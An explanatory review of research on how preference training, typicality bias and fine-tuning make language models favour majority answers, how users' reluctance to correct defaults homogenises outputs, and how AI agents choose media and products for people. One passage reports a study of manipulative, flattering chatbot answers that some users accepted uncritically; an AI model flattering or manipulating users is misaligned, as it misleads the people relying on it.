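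Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) prove a general version of this in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. They measure variety by the "collision" probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. For a 70 to 30 split, it is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. They show that the gap between the model's collision probability and the population's can't exceed the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between their answer distributions. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and here it equals the amount by which the model's predictions fall short of the best possible. As the predictions improve, the model's variety therefore has to approach the population's.

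The majority gains when software turns probabilities into choices. Most systems have a "temperature" setting T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If answer A has a probability of 70% and answer B has 30%, T = 1 leaves the split unchanged. T = 0.5 squares the probabilities to 0.49 and 0.09, which rescales to 84% for A. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks A. Training that rewards good answers instead of imitating common ones is the other source of amplification.

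### How preference training turns a split into near-unanimity

Suppose 100 raters compare answers A and B, and 70 prefer A. A developer using reinforcement learning from human feedback first fits a reward model, which gives each answer a number r. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Setting the left side to 0.7 and solving gives a reward gap r_A − r_B of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Pooling loses information about individual preferences, because the gap is the same whether 70 people firmly want A and 30 firmly want B, or all 100 waver and pick A seven times in ten.

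The developer then trains the model to earn as much reward as possible, minus a penalty for moving away from the model it started as. The penalty is β times the KL divergence between the trained and starting models. The best solution is

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives answer y, π₀(y) is the same probability for the starting model, r(y) is the answer's reward, β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. When there are two answers and raters split 70 to 30 in favour of A, training multiplies the odds of A by (0.7/0.3) raised to the power 1/β. The table gives A's share after training for this split.

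| A's share in the starting model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |
| 70% | 84% | 93% | 99.99% |
| 10% | 21% | 38% | 99.8% |

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence. Under this interpretation, setting β = 0.1 means counting the same evidence ten times.

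The middle row shows perfectly representative data. The model starts at 70%, and the raters agree with the data. Even at β = 1, the majority's share rises to 84% because the formula counts the same preference in both the text and the ratings.

The bottom row resembles the wedding in Yogyakarta. Suppose local raters prefer cash by 70 to 30, but the model learned from text where boxed presents dominate and initially chooses cash 10% of the time. At β = 1, the model still mostly chooses boxed presents, as the foreign majority would. At β = 0.1, it chooses cash almost every time, as the local majority would, and guests who would rather give something else lose out. A β of about 0.28 would match the raters' 70%, but it would be wrong for a question where the model started from a different percentage, and training normally uses one β for all questions.

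Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, called the extreme form of this "preference collapse", in which the model almost ignores minority preferences. They show that it can happen even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly. If training doesn't penalise the model for departing from its starting point, a 51 to 49 split is enough for the best solution to give only the majority's answer. Adding a penalty makes the trained model inherit the starting model's bias, and replacing KL divergence, the usual measure of that departure, with others in the same mathematical family doesn't remove it.

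Xiao and colleagues tested how lopsided starting models are by generating two responses per prompt with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and comparing their probabilities. The starting model very often gave one response nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. This is weaker evidence about opinions than it looks, because each extra token lowers a response's probability, so a long answer can be far less probable than a short one that makes the same recommendation. Xiao and colleagues suspect that length explains much of the pattern.

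Their remedy replaces the penalty with a bonus for keeping the model's answers varied. The optimal probabilities are then proportional to exp(r), which gives a 70 to 30 split whatever the starting model preferred. The first version mostly produced gibberish on OPT-1.3B, because almost all possible strings of tokens are meaningless and each received a little probability. A revised version applies the bonus only to responses that the starting model finds plausible. It reduced the distance between the model's preferences and the reward model's by 29% on Llama-2-7B and 41% on OPT-1.3B. Both models are now very old, and the comparison was with the reward model's preferences, not people's. Even if the method worked perfectly, the model would choose between answers at random in a 70 to 30 split, so an agent that couldn't tell its users apart would satisfy 58% of them.

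Later work has mostly confirmed that the training objective is at fault. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that even a perfect optimiser would collapse under common settings, such as a low β, because the target distribution itself is concentrated. Their fix, MARA, defines a target with several peaks. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to reward maximisation, which the KL penalty counteracts but does not remove. It proposes dividing each reward by the answer's current probability, so that answers the model gives more often receive less reward.

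*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse, in the sense that no answer with some starting probability ever falls to exactly zero. This doesn't contradict the results above, because the probability can still become very small. From an even start with β = 0.1, B's share is about one in 4,800, even though 30% want it.

The formula describes where training would end if it ran to completion, but developers stop earlier. Xiao and colleagues note that stopping early reduces the bias without removing it. Early stopping also explains why a real model trained with a very low β, or none, may keep more variety than the last column of the table shows.

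### Raters who like what is familiar

So far the raters have preferred A on its merits. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that the majority would gain even if raters thought A and B equally good, because of typicality bias, people's tendency to like text that is familiar and easy to process.

To test this, researchers took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, in which both responses answered the same prompt and had the same correctness score. They measured how predictable each response was to a model that had only been pretrained. The odds that raters had found a response more helpful than its pair rose by a factor of 1.42 for each standard deviation by which it was more predictable when measured with Llama 3.1 405B, and by 1.47 with GLM 4.5. In four other preference datasets, the preferred response was the more predictable one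 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance.

Two equally correct responses can still differ in quality. Clear, well-organised writing is probably both more predictable and more helpful, so some of the effect may reflect good judgment. One of the four extra datasets contains ratings by GPT-4, so it isn't evidence of what people like.

If the bias is real, its effect follows from the earlier formula. Zhang and colleagues write the reward as the answer's true quality plus α times the logarithm of its probability in the starting model, where α is the strength of the liking for typical text. When A and B have the same true quality, the trained model's probabilities are proportional to

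π₀(y)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

This works like lowering the sampling temperature. With α = 0.57, as estimated with Llama, an answer A that starts at 70% ends at 79% when β = 1 and at 99.7% when β = 0.1, even though no rater prefers A to B. The estimate of α comes from averages per token, while the formula concerns whole answers, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but don't predict the size of the effect. For cultural bias, the direction of the effect matters more than its size. The model favours whatever is most common in the pretraining text even more strongly after training, and a user in Jakarta may therefore get answers based on another culture's customs.

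Using AI raters doesn't avoid the problem. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that AI judges gave more support to text they found predictable, and that a judge assigned about twice as much probability to each token of text from its own model family as to each token from other families. Whether predictability causes the higher ratings is unresolved. But *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that post-training made a model's writing more predictable while barely increasing its preference for predictable text as a judge, so this preference may not grow with every round of models judging models.

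Reward models are also less reliable when people like several answers about equally. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of many responses to open-ended requests. Scores from reward models and AI judges tracked the human averages noticeably less well where people rated the responses about equally or disagreed with one another. The models gave different scores to answers that people liked about equally, and training on those scores can turn the difference into a firm preference for one answer.

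Zhang and colleagues propose asking the model for several answers and a probability for each. In creative writing, this increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this method did no better than simply asking for all the answers at once. With either method, an agent still has to choose from a list, unless it shows the list to the user, which amounts to asking the user what they want.

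### How much of the narrowing comes from preferences

Zhang and colleagues' own data suggest that raters cause only part of the loss of variety. The team followed Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model, through its training and scored how much its poems differed from one another. The score fell from 45.4% for the pretrained model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference training, so about 70% of the loss came before any preference data was used.

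Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss of variety through 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They generated 16 outputs per prompt on 15 kinds of task and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. In the Think line, whose example answers came from just two other models, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the pretrained model's variety and preference training only another 4%. In the Instruct line, which drew on more varied sources, the losses were 38% and 23%. The two lines kept similar shares of the original variety, 38% and 34%. Versions that skipped both stages and used only reinforcement learning kept 93%. Which stage removes the most variety seems to depend largely on the data, which fits the earlier finding that fine-tuning did most to narrow the range of countries a model mentions.

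The Think line lost 78% of its variety on PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested topics. But answers can become similar in wording and subject and still disagree. In a separate test for contradiction, the Think model's answers to these prompts still conflicted with one another, and Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was a real range of views or incoherence. The Instruct model's answers became more similar in wording and subject, and also contradicted one another less. On tasks with checkable answers, part of the lost variety consisted of mistakes, so some of the loss was welcome.

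These comparisons had no reference population, so they measure homogenisation relative to an earlier version of the model. Skobelev and colleagues compared models with people, using three large opinion surveys and four small models from the Gemma and Qwen families. In three of the four, two answers from the model matched between 1.6 and 2.9 times as often as two answers from survey respondents. In the 70 to 30 example, two people would give the same answer 58% of the time, so an agent that always chose A would have a ratio of 1/0.58, or about 1.7. After enough fine-tuning on respondents' answers, the ratio was close to 1 for all four models. On programming problems, some models began with more variety than human programmers, and fine-tuning reduced it.

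Language models therefore do not inevitably lose variety, but the remedy requires many answers from the right population and applies to training that imitates those answers. Skobelev and colleagues note that the distortions from preference training persist however much preference data a developer collects. Their measure also does not record which option is popular, so it would not detect a model that swapped the shares of A and B.

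### Similar answers from different companies

If each company's model amplified a different option, users who wanted B could switch to a model that favoured it. To test how alike the models are, Jiang and colleagues gave more than 70 of them 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users. They reported detailed results for 25 of the models, with 50 responses per request from each. A program turned each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then used these lists to score how similar two responses were, with 1 for identical meaning.

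Jiang and colleagues found that responses from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and DeepSeek-V3 was about as close to OpenAI's GPT-4o (0.81) as to Alibaba's Qwen-Max (0.82). When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". The 50 most similar responses to a request came from about eight different models on average. The researchers couldn't identify the cause, but suggest shared data or training on other models' output.

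*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of the original study with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The similarity between responses from the same model was almost unchanged, at 0.805. In the newer models' 750 responses to a request for a metaphor about time, 80.5% compared it to a river. The share was 90.2% in 2,150 responses from 43 of the original study's models.

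Schaeffer and colleagues dispute what the scores mean. For scale, Jiang and colleagues had given the similarity of responses to unrelated requests, which is close to 0.1. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. A high score can therefore mean little more than that both responses are on topic. Some convergence remained, since the original study's pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

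More seriously, neither team measured how varied people's answers are. The river is among the oldest human metaphors for time, and if 80% of people would also choose it, the models aren't amplifying anything. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers from crowdworkers, but set the submissions aside because they suspected language models had written most of them.

They did reduce the convergence somewhat by rewording the prompt, for example by telling the model to avoid what most models would write. This cut the most common idea's share of the responses they could classify from 48% to about 35%, but didn't significantly increase the number of distinct ideas. Karouzos and colleagues had concluded that nothing done after training can fix the loss on its own, but the only such change they tested was switching off the model's written reasoning.

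There is some evidence that models also converge in their choices, which are more relevant to errands than metaphors are. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models including Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.6, found that every model overwhelmingly picked an item labelled "Recommended". Given four blank options, most models favoured option C. Someone who wants an item without that label may gain little by switching to another company's agent.

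## Why users accept the default instead of correcting it

Users often accept a default they dislike because explaining a preference takes effort and the default may be good enough. If everyone corrected the defaults they disliked, majority amplification would be a minor problem. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023; last revised November 2026) models this trade-off mathematically. It assumes an ideal agent, whose assumptions match the true spread of preferences and which makes the best possible guess from whatever a user tells it. Outputs in the model still become more alike, even though the users are rational and know how the agent works.

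### What it costs to be understood

Suppose the only open question about the reply to the wedding invitation is how formal it should be. In the model, preferences on a scale like this follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and d is the distance between a user's preference and the mean. The agent's default is 0, which is the best guess about the preference of a user who has said nothing.

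The user can improve on this guess with a longer prompt, some examples or a few edits. The model combines all of these into a single message, which equals her true preference plus random noise, since a short exchange conveys a taste only roughly. More effort reduces the noise. The agent then produces a weighted average:

output = (1 − w) × message + w × default

The weight w on the default depends on how noisy the user's message is. If the noise has variance v, then w = v/(1 + v), so a vague message leaves the output close to the default. If the user sends no message, w = 1.

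A user's loss has two parts. One is the fidelity error, the expected squared gap between the output and what she wanted, which works out as w²d² + w(1 − w). The w²d² comes from the pull of the default and the rest from the noise in her own message. The other part is effort, which Castro and colleagues measure by how much the message narrows down her preference compared with knowing only the bell curve. That amount is −½ ln w, and the model multiplies it by an interaction cost, λ. When λ = 1, her loss is

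w²d² + w(1 − w) − ½ ln w

Each halving of w takes the same effort (0.35) for every user, but it benefits users more the further they are from the mean. For the 61% of the population within √0.75 (about 0.87) of the mean, no message is worth the effort, so they accept the default. Anyone further out does best with w = 1/(1 + √(4d² − 3)), where d is their distance from the mean.

| Distance from the mean | Weight on the default | Average output | Fidelity error | Effort | Total loss |
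|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.87 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 1.57 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 2.56 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 1.28 |

Users get the worst-fitting replies when they are just close enough to the default that they don't bother to correct it. A user at a distance of 0.87 from the default gets a reply that fits her worse than the one a user at 3 gets. Users beyond 0.87 correct the default and get roughly the reply they want, with the error shrinking toward 0.25 as distance increases. But the time they spend correcting grows faster than the error shrinks, so their total loss keeps rising.

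She could also write the reply herself. In the model, working alone carries a fixed penalty, Γ. If Γ = 1, everyone further than about 1.45 from the mean (15% of the population) would write their own reply and get exactly what they wanted.

If everyone uses the agent, 61% of the replies are identical, with a formality of exactly 0, which almost nobody wanted. The other replies are, on average, closer to the middle than their senders wanted. The variance of the replies is about 0.53, compared with 1 for the preferences. Castro and colleagues prove that variance always falls when everyone uses the agent, and that it falls further as λ rises. If people can work alone, the most unusual users stop using the agent when λ is very high, which restores some of the variety.

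### A default that is off-centre or too narrow

So far the agent's assumptions have matched the population. Castro and colleagues also consider an agent whose bell curve is centred in the wrong place, which they call directional bias. Kellogg Insight's *The Big Trade-off at the Heart of Generative AI*, an account of the research for general readers, gives the example of whether a text calls an event a "protest" or a "riot". An agent that applies one country's manners in another also has this bias. With censoring bias, the centre is right but the curve is too narrow, so the agent treats unusual preferences as rarer than they are. Filtering unusual views out of the training data would have this effect.

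A directional bias helps the users it favors and hurts the others, and when the bias is small these effects nearly cancel on average. Suppose nobody corrects the agent and its default moves from 0 to 0.1. The average fidelity error rises only from 1 to 1.01, which a satisfaction survey would probably miss, even though every reply has shifted by 0.1.

Correction reduces the shift. Castro and colleagues prove that the lean in people's outputs never exceeds the lean in the agent, and that it vanishes as either λ or Γ approaches zero. It reaches its full size only when correcting the agent and working alone are both prohibitively expensive. The model's formulas give these figures for two interaction costs when everyone uses the agent:

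| | λ = 1 | λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Users who accept the default | 61% | 46% |
| Variance of outputs (1 for preferences) | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Share of a small lean that reaches the average output | 39% | 15% |

Even when correcting the output takes a quarter of the effort, nearly half of users still accept the default, but they are the ones with the least to correct. A company can therefore limit the harm from a bias it hasn't found by making its agent easier to steer. Castro and colleagues expect biases to spread most through tools designed for speed, such as the writing assistant Grammarly, or tools that handle complex tasks with little interaction. An agent that completes a whole errand from a one-sentence request fits that description.

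Censoring bias affects people differently depending on how unusual they are, in either direction. At λ = 1, slightly narrowing the agent's curve doesn't affect the 61% who say nothing. It helps the 7% between 0.87 and 1, because the agent gives less weight to the noise in their messages, and it hurts the 32% further out. The harm grows quickly, and if the agent's curve were half as wide as the population's, the loss for a user at 2 would rise from 1.12 to 1.58.

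An agent can serve users better by assuming that their preferences vary more than they actually do. If the agent's curve were twice as wide as the population's, the same user's loss would fall to 0.99, since she would need to say less to get a good result. Castro and colleagues prove that a slightly wider curve improves average welfare when everyone uses the agent and λ is at least 2, and their numerical examples show the same for lower values of λ. Users near the mean lose little or nothing. The calculation leaves out any benefit of censoring, such as preventing dangerous uses.

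### When outputs train the next model

As more text comes from AI, developers may train later models on it. Castro and colleagues model this as a loop in which everyone uses the agent, the next agent's picture of what people want is based entirely on the resulting outputs, and users then decide again how much to tell it. Users' real preferences stay the same throughout the model.

In simulations with λ = 1, more than 60% of outputs were at the default in every round. Many of the rest clustered around a few peaks on either side of it, so outputs can polarise even as they converge. Overall variance fell over the rounds. As the agent's curve narrows, the same message moves the output less, so users need more effort to get an output that matches what they want equally well.

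Whether variety disappears completely depends on the most extreme users. If preferences have a minimum and a maximum, no user can gain more than a fixed amount by correcting the default. Eventually even the most extreme users stop making corrections, and after a finite number of rounds all outputs are identical.

If preferences have no limits, there is always someone with preferences extreme enough to find a message worthwhile, so the outputs still differ after any finite number of rounds, but their variance may still shrink toward zero. Castro and colleagues believe this happens when preferences follow a bell curve, but they have not proved it. Their simulations can't settle the question because a computer has to cut off the tails of the curve, which makes the preferences bounded.

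When the tails are very heavy, meaning that extreme preferences are common enough to make the population's variance infinite, the variance of outputs stays infinite in every round. Most people can still get the default, because a small number of extreme outputs is enough to keep the variance infinite.

Most real preferences are bounded. For example, there is a limit to how formal a reply can be. The most pessimistic of these results would therefore apply if its other conditions held. But it requires that everyone use the agent, that each new model be trained only on the previous model's outputs, and that λ never approach zero. Each remedy that Castro and colleagues examine relaxes one of these conditions.

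The variance can't fall to zero if Γ is finite. Suppose Γ = 2. At first the agent is good enough that almost nobody stops using it. But if its outputs converged on 0, the 16% of people more than √2 from the mean would do better working alone, and their work would put variety back into the training data. In the simulations, unusual users repeatedly leave, then return when the next agent improves. The proof guarantees a minimum variance of only about 0.06 in this case, but the simulated variance can stay well above that. Working alone protects variety less if relying on the agent makes these users worse at doing the work themselves.

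Castro and colleagues construct a sequence in which the effort of interacting with the AI falls and the variance of its outputs returns to its original level. When preferences are bounded, they also construct a sequence in which the effort falls to zero too slowly to stop all outputs from becoming identical. The next agent then treats all users as having the same preferences, so their messages don't change its output and later improvements to the interface have no effect.

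In the simulations, replacing 1% of each round's training data with work from the most unusual 1% of people kept the variance at 0.57. Replacing half of the data with work from the most typical half of people kept it at only 0.05. The difference for most users was smaller, because variance is sensitive to extreme outputs. About 60% of outputs were at the default with the unusual data, compared with about 80% with the typical data.

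### How real requests and users differ

The model puts preferences on a single scale, and Castro and colleagues expect the same forces to act on each attribute of a more complicated request. Evidence from programming suggests that some attributes converge much more than others. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied 61,565 public submissions to contests on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. Many of the programs set a random seed, an arbitrary number that makes their random steps repeatable. Programmers already liked the number 42 because of a Douglas Adams novel, and when ChatGPT was released, about 42% of the submissions that set a seed used that number. By May 2026 the share had reached 91.9%, compared with the roughly 55% expected from the trend before ChatGPT.

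Burtch found that the code's wording had also become more alike, but its overall approach had not, and the most distinctive code was as distinctive as before. However, contests with more AI-written comments had slightly more similar approaches. His explanation is that contestants tell the AI which algorithm they want and let it choose the random seed. The evidence rests on timing and association. Contests also reward originality, so approaches might converge more in routine work.

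Typing a different seed takes a second, so effort alone can't explain why contestants kept the default. Most presumably didn't care which number they got. The model's λ covers both effort and indifference, because it measures effort relative to how much the user values a close match. But a detail the user doesn't think about can still matter to someone else. The guest in Jakarta might never mention the register of her reply, but her colleague would notice it immediately.

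Preferences also tend to come in bundles, so one answer can help an agent predict several others. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) models a request with several yes-or-no preferences and two types of user who tend to want opposite things. The agent chooses how many preferences to ask about, and each question burdens the user as much as one wrong guess. Suppose 90% of users belong to the larger type and everyone has exactly their type's preferences. With 30 preferences, an agent that assumes the larger type gets three wrong on average, and one question would reveal all 30. With only three preferences, it gets 0.3 wrong on average, so asking isn't worthwhile.

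In that last case, the agent gets every preference of the smaller type wrong and never asks those users anything. In Castro and colleagues' result, by contrast, the most unusual users communicate the most and so get a fairly close match. Those users start the correction themselves because they know they are unusual, while an agent deciding whether to ask lacks that information. The finding that unusual users recover most of their fidelity therefore depends on their speaking up without being asked, and on the agent giving them a chance to do so before it acts.

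Another simplification is that preferences lie on a continuous scale, where stating one exactly would take infinite effort. The pull of the default therefore never quite disappears for anyone who uses the agent. With a few distinct options, the effort is finite. Castro and colleagues consider a population split evenly between preferences of −1 and 1. If λ = 1, the effort of stating one's preference exactly counts as a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, while accepting the default of 0 gives a loss of 1. Everyone would therefore state their preference, and no variety would be lost.

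The model therefore suits tone better than a budget or a vegetarian diet, which a user can state in a few words. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) describes users who struggle to convey tone and style and adjust their prompts by trial and error. The model also works poorly for choices between kinds of things, because its default is an average, and an agent choosing a gift can't average an envelope of cash and a rice cooker.

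Castro and colleagues assume that users know the agent's default and can predict how it will respond, in order to show that outputs converge even when users understand the agent perfectly. The more hopeful finding, that users push back against the agent's bias, depends on their noticing it. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, had 2,582 people write about contested issues with biased suggestions from an AI. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). Most participants were unaware of the bias in the suggestions.

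The attitudes that participants reported in a survey afterwards also moved toward the AI's position. The model holds preferences fixed, so it does not include this effect. A user whose views have shifted toward the default will find it suits her better, and her measured fidelity error will fall even though the agent has not improved.

Some people accept a default because they trust the AI more than themselves. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbot behaviour, reports that a few participants accepted such behaviour for this reason. One, who rated their own understanding of AI as very low, said of a flattering answer, "I would immediately assume that the AI is right". A better interface wouldn't help these users much, because they see no need to correct the answer.

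Other users have not yet decided what they want. *Beyond expert users* (2026) tested shopping agents with simulated users who form their preferences during the conversation. All the language models did well when given a full list of preferences, and all did worse when they had to learn the preferences by talking to the user. Easier communication helps these users only if the conversation also helps them work out what they want.

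The main results assume that interacting with the agent takes the same effort for everyone, but some users may find it harder to correct. In an experiment with Indian and American writers, *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) found that the Indian participants accepted more suggestions but gained less speed from each one. It suggests that they may have relied on the AI too much, or that the suggestions may have taken them more effort to modify. If the second explanation is right, correcting the default takes the most effort for the people furthest from it. Castro and colleagues simulated only the opposite case, in which unusual users communicate with less effort and variety declines more slowly. In the worked example, a user at 1 would stop correcting the agent altogether if interacting with it took twice the effort.

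## What agents choose for individuals, with and without a personal profile

When users don't correct an agent's defaults, its biases determine what they get. An agent that knows nothing about its user tends to pick popular things more often than people do when choosing for themselves. A personal profile weakens this tendency and sometimes reverses it, but the agent may still choose what suits a type of person rather than the individual user.

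### Choosing between things a person already likes

*The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) compared agents' choices with people's in two studies. The first used data from 1,000 US Facebook users, collected through an app that ran from 2007 to 2012. For each user, the researchers drew 100 pages the person followed, such as those of musicians, brands and newspapers, and paired them at random. GPT-4o then picked one page from each of the 50 pairs.

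The generic agent received only the names of the two pages. The personalised agent also received the user's age and gender, ten other pages the user followed, and a 20-line description that GPT-4o had written from the user's status updates. Users followed both pages in every pair, so neither agent could pick something outside their tastes. Nobody knew which of the two a user liked more, so the baseline was a random page from each pair. An agent that did not favour popular pages would match that baseline on average.

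In the study, a set of choices counts as distinctive if its pages have few followers. In the dataset, Eminem's page had 12,353 followers and Edith Piaf's had 69. Both agents chose less distinctive pages than the baseline, by 0.21 standard deviations for the generic agent and 0.08 for the personalised one. These figures are values of Cohen's d, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. Both effects are small. If the scores followed a bell curve, the generic agent's average set would rank at about the 42nd percentile of baseline sets for distinctiveness, and the personalised agent's at about the 47th.

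Matz and colleagues also measured how varied each person's set of pages was. Both agents spread their choices less evenly than the baseline across Facebook's categories, such as music, sports and television, and the difference was larger for the personalised agent (d = −0.31) than for the generic agent (d = −0.21). On a second measure, which compares the personalities of the pages' typical followers, the personalised agent's sets were slightly less varied than the baseline (d = −0.09) and the generic agent's were slightly more varied (d = +0.12).

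The narrowing of one person's interests probably has the same cause as the majority's advantage among many users. The personalised agent had instructions to consider what aligned most with the user's preferences, and it judged each pair separately. If someone's interests are 70% family life and 30% motor racing, the family page is the better guess in every choice between the two, so the agent never picks the racing page.

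### Films, books and podcasts

In the second study, 348 people browsed catalogues of 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts and chose 10 to 15 items from each, for a total of 12,097 choices. They had also shared their ChatGPT histories, which GPT-5.2 condensed into a 20-line summary of each person. GPT-5-mini then chose the same number of items from the same catalogues, with or without the summary. The researchers measured popularity using outside data, such as the number of Goodreads ratings for books.

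The generic agent's choices were far less distinctive than people's (d = −2.20), an effect about ten times as large as in the Facebook study. This may be partly because an agent choosing from 150 films can fill its whole list with hits, while an agent choosing between two pages can favour the famous one only to a limited extent. But the personalised agent's choices were more distinctive than people's (d = +0.74).

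That second result qualifies the paper's headline claim that AI agents reduce both the distinctiveness and the diversity of people's choices, because neither agent reduced both here. The generic agent reduced distinctiveness but slightly increased diversity on both measures. The personalised agent increased distinctiveness, reduced diversity on one measure and made no detectable difference on the other.

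But a more distinctive list does not necessarily match a person's own choices better. People's own picks were considerably more popular than a random draw from the catalogue (d = 0.98), so an agent choosing at random would have produced more distinctive lists than the personalised agent. Participants who made unusual choices were generally no more likely than others to get unusual choices from an agent that had read their chat summary. Average distinctiveness can rise because the agent gives obscure documentaries to someone who wanted a blockbuster.

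Distinctiveness also does not measure whether two users' lists overlap. If an agent recommended the same little-known podcast to everyone, every list would look distinctive while the users' choices became more alike. So the result is good evidence that a profile can remove the lean toward popular items, but weaker evidence that it prevents homogenisation.

Some participants saw the catalogue in random order, some in an order that a model had chosen for a general audience, and some in an order that it had chosen for them individually. Choices barely differed between these groups. Having a model order the catalogue therefore had little effect on what was chosen, while having it make the choices had a large effect.

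### One choice at a time

The agents described so far chose each list all at once. Matz and colleagues also ran versions that chose one item at a time, and versions that saw the person's actual picks in that category, with or without the chat summary. Agents that saw the picks could not choose the same items. The table gives the difference from people's own choices, in standard deviations. "Content", which the paper calls psychological diversity, measures how much the items' descriptions differ in meaning.

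| What the agent knew | How it chose | Distinctiveness | Variety of genre | Variety of content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All at once | −2.20 | +0.29 | +0.29 |
| Chat summary | All at once | +0.74 | −0.02 (n.s.) | −0.18 |
| The person's picks | All at once | −0.20 | −0.04 (n.s.) | −0.29 |
| Summary and picks | All at once | +0.69 | −0.02 (n.s.) | +0.03 (n.s.) |
| Nothing | One at a time | −2.44 | −0.80 | −0.15 |
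| Chat summary | One at a time | +0.57 | −0.16 | −0.42 |
| The person's picks | One at a time | +0.49 | −1.58 | −1.04 |
| Summary and picks | One at a time | +0.71 | −0.83 | −0.65 |

*n.s. = not statistically significant*

Choosing one at a time reduced variety in every case. An agent that writes a whole list can see that it already has six thrillers and add a comedy. The generic agent that chose one at a time had no record of its earlier picks, so it made its best guess from scratch at each step, and it scored below people on all three measures.

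The agent that started from the person's own picks did keep a record, which made its choices more repetitive. It added each new item to the history it used for its next choice, so a person who began with several thrillers could keep getting more of them. According to the paper, choosing in sequence also worsened the loss of distinctiveness, but that holds only for the generic agent and the one with the chat summary. The choices of the agent with the person's picks became more distinctive, perhaps because they had drifted into a niche.

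People usually ask an agent for one thing at a time, such as a film tonight and then a restaurant on Friday. The lower half of the table may therefore be the better guide to what an agent with a growing memory file would do over a year.

People with unusual or varied tastes were noticeably more likely to get unusual or varied lists when the agent saw their past picks and chose the whole list at once. Past choices of the same kind seem to give an agent more information about how a person differs from others than a general description does, even though the agent overuses them.

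### What shopping agents buy

An agent's purchases affect sellers as well as users. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues built a mock online shop and recorded what agents bought while shuffling the products around the page. In the 2025 tests, which used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agents often concentrated their purchases on a few products and never bought some of the others. Different models favored different products, and replacing a model with its successor could drastically change market shares.

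The researchers assigned positions and badges at random, so they could measure the effect of each. An "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to about 20% with GPT-4.1, 24% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to buy it. If a shop gives its badges and top positions to products that already sell well, agents will add to those products' lead even without information about their popularity.

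The experiment had no human comparison group. Human shoppers also favour products that have badges or appear at the top of the page, so the results show concentrated demand but not majority amplification.

Telling the agents to ignore a product's position had little effect. When they were also told to prioritise price, they became much more sensitive to it and the badge influenced them less, though position still had some effect. This is relevant to profiles because a specific preference, unlike a general request to be unbiased, gave the agents another basis for choosing.

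Newer agents seem to behave in broadly the same way. A later poster from Besbes and colleagues, which features Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, reports that models still make different choices and that sales may concentrate on a few sellers. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), GPT-5.1 agents played both the customers and the experts in simulated markets where customers can't judge which service they need. Market concentration rose sharply, with single experts attracting the vast majority of customers.

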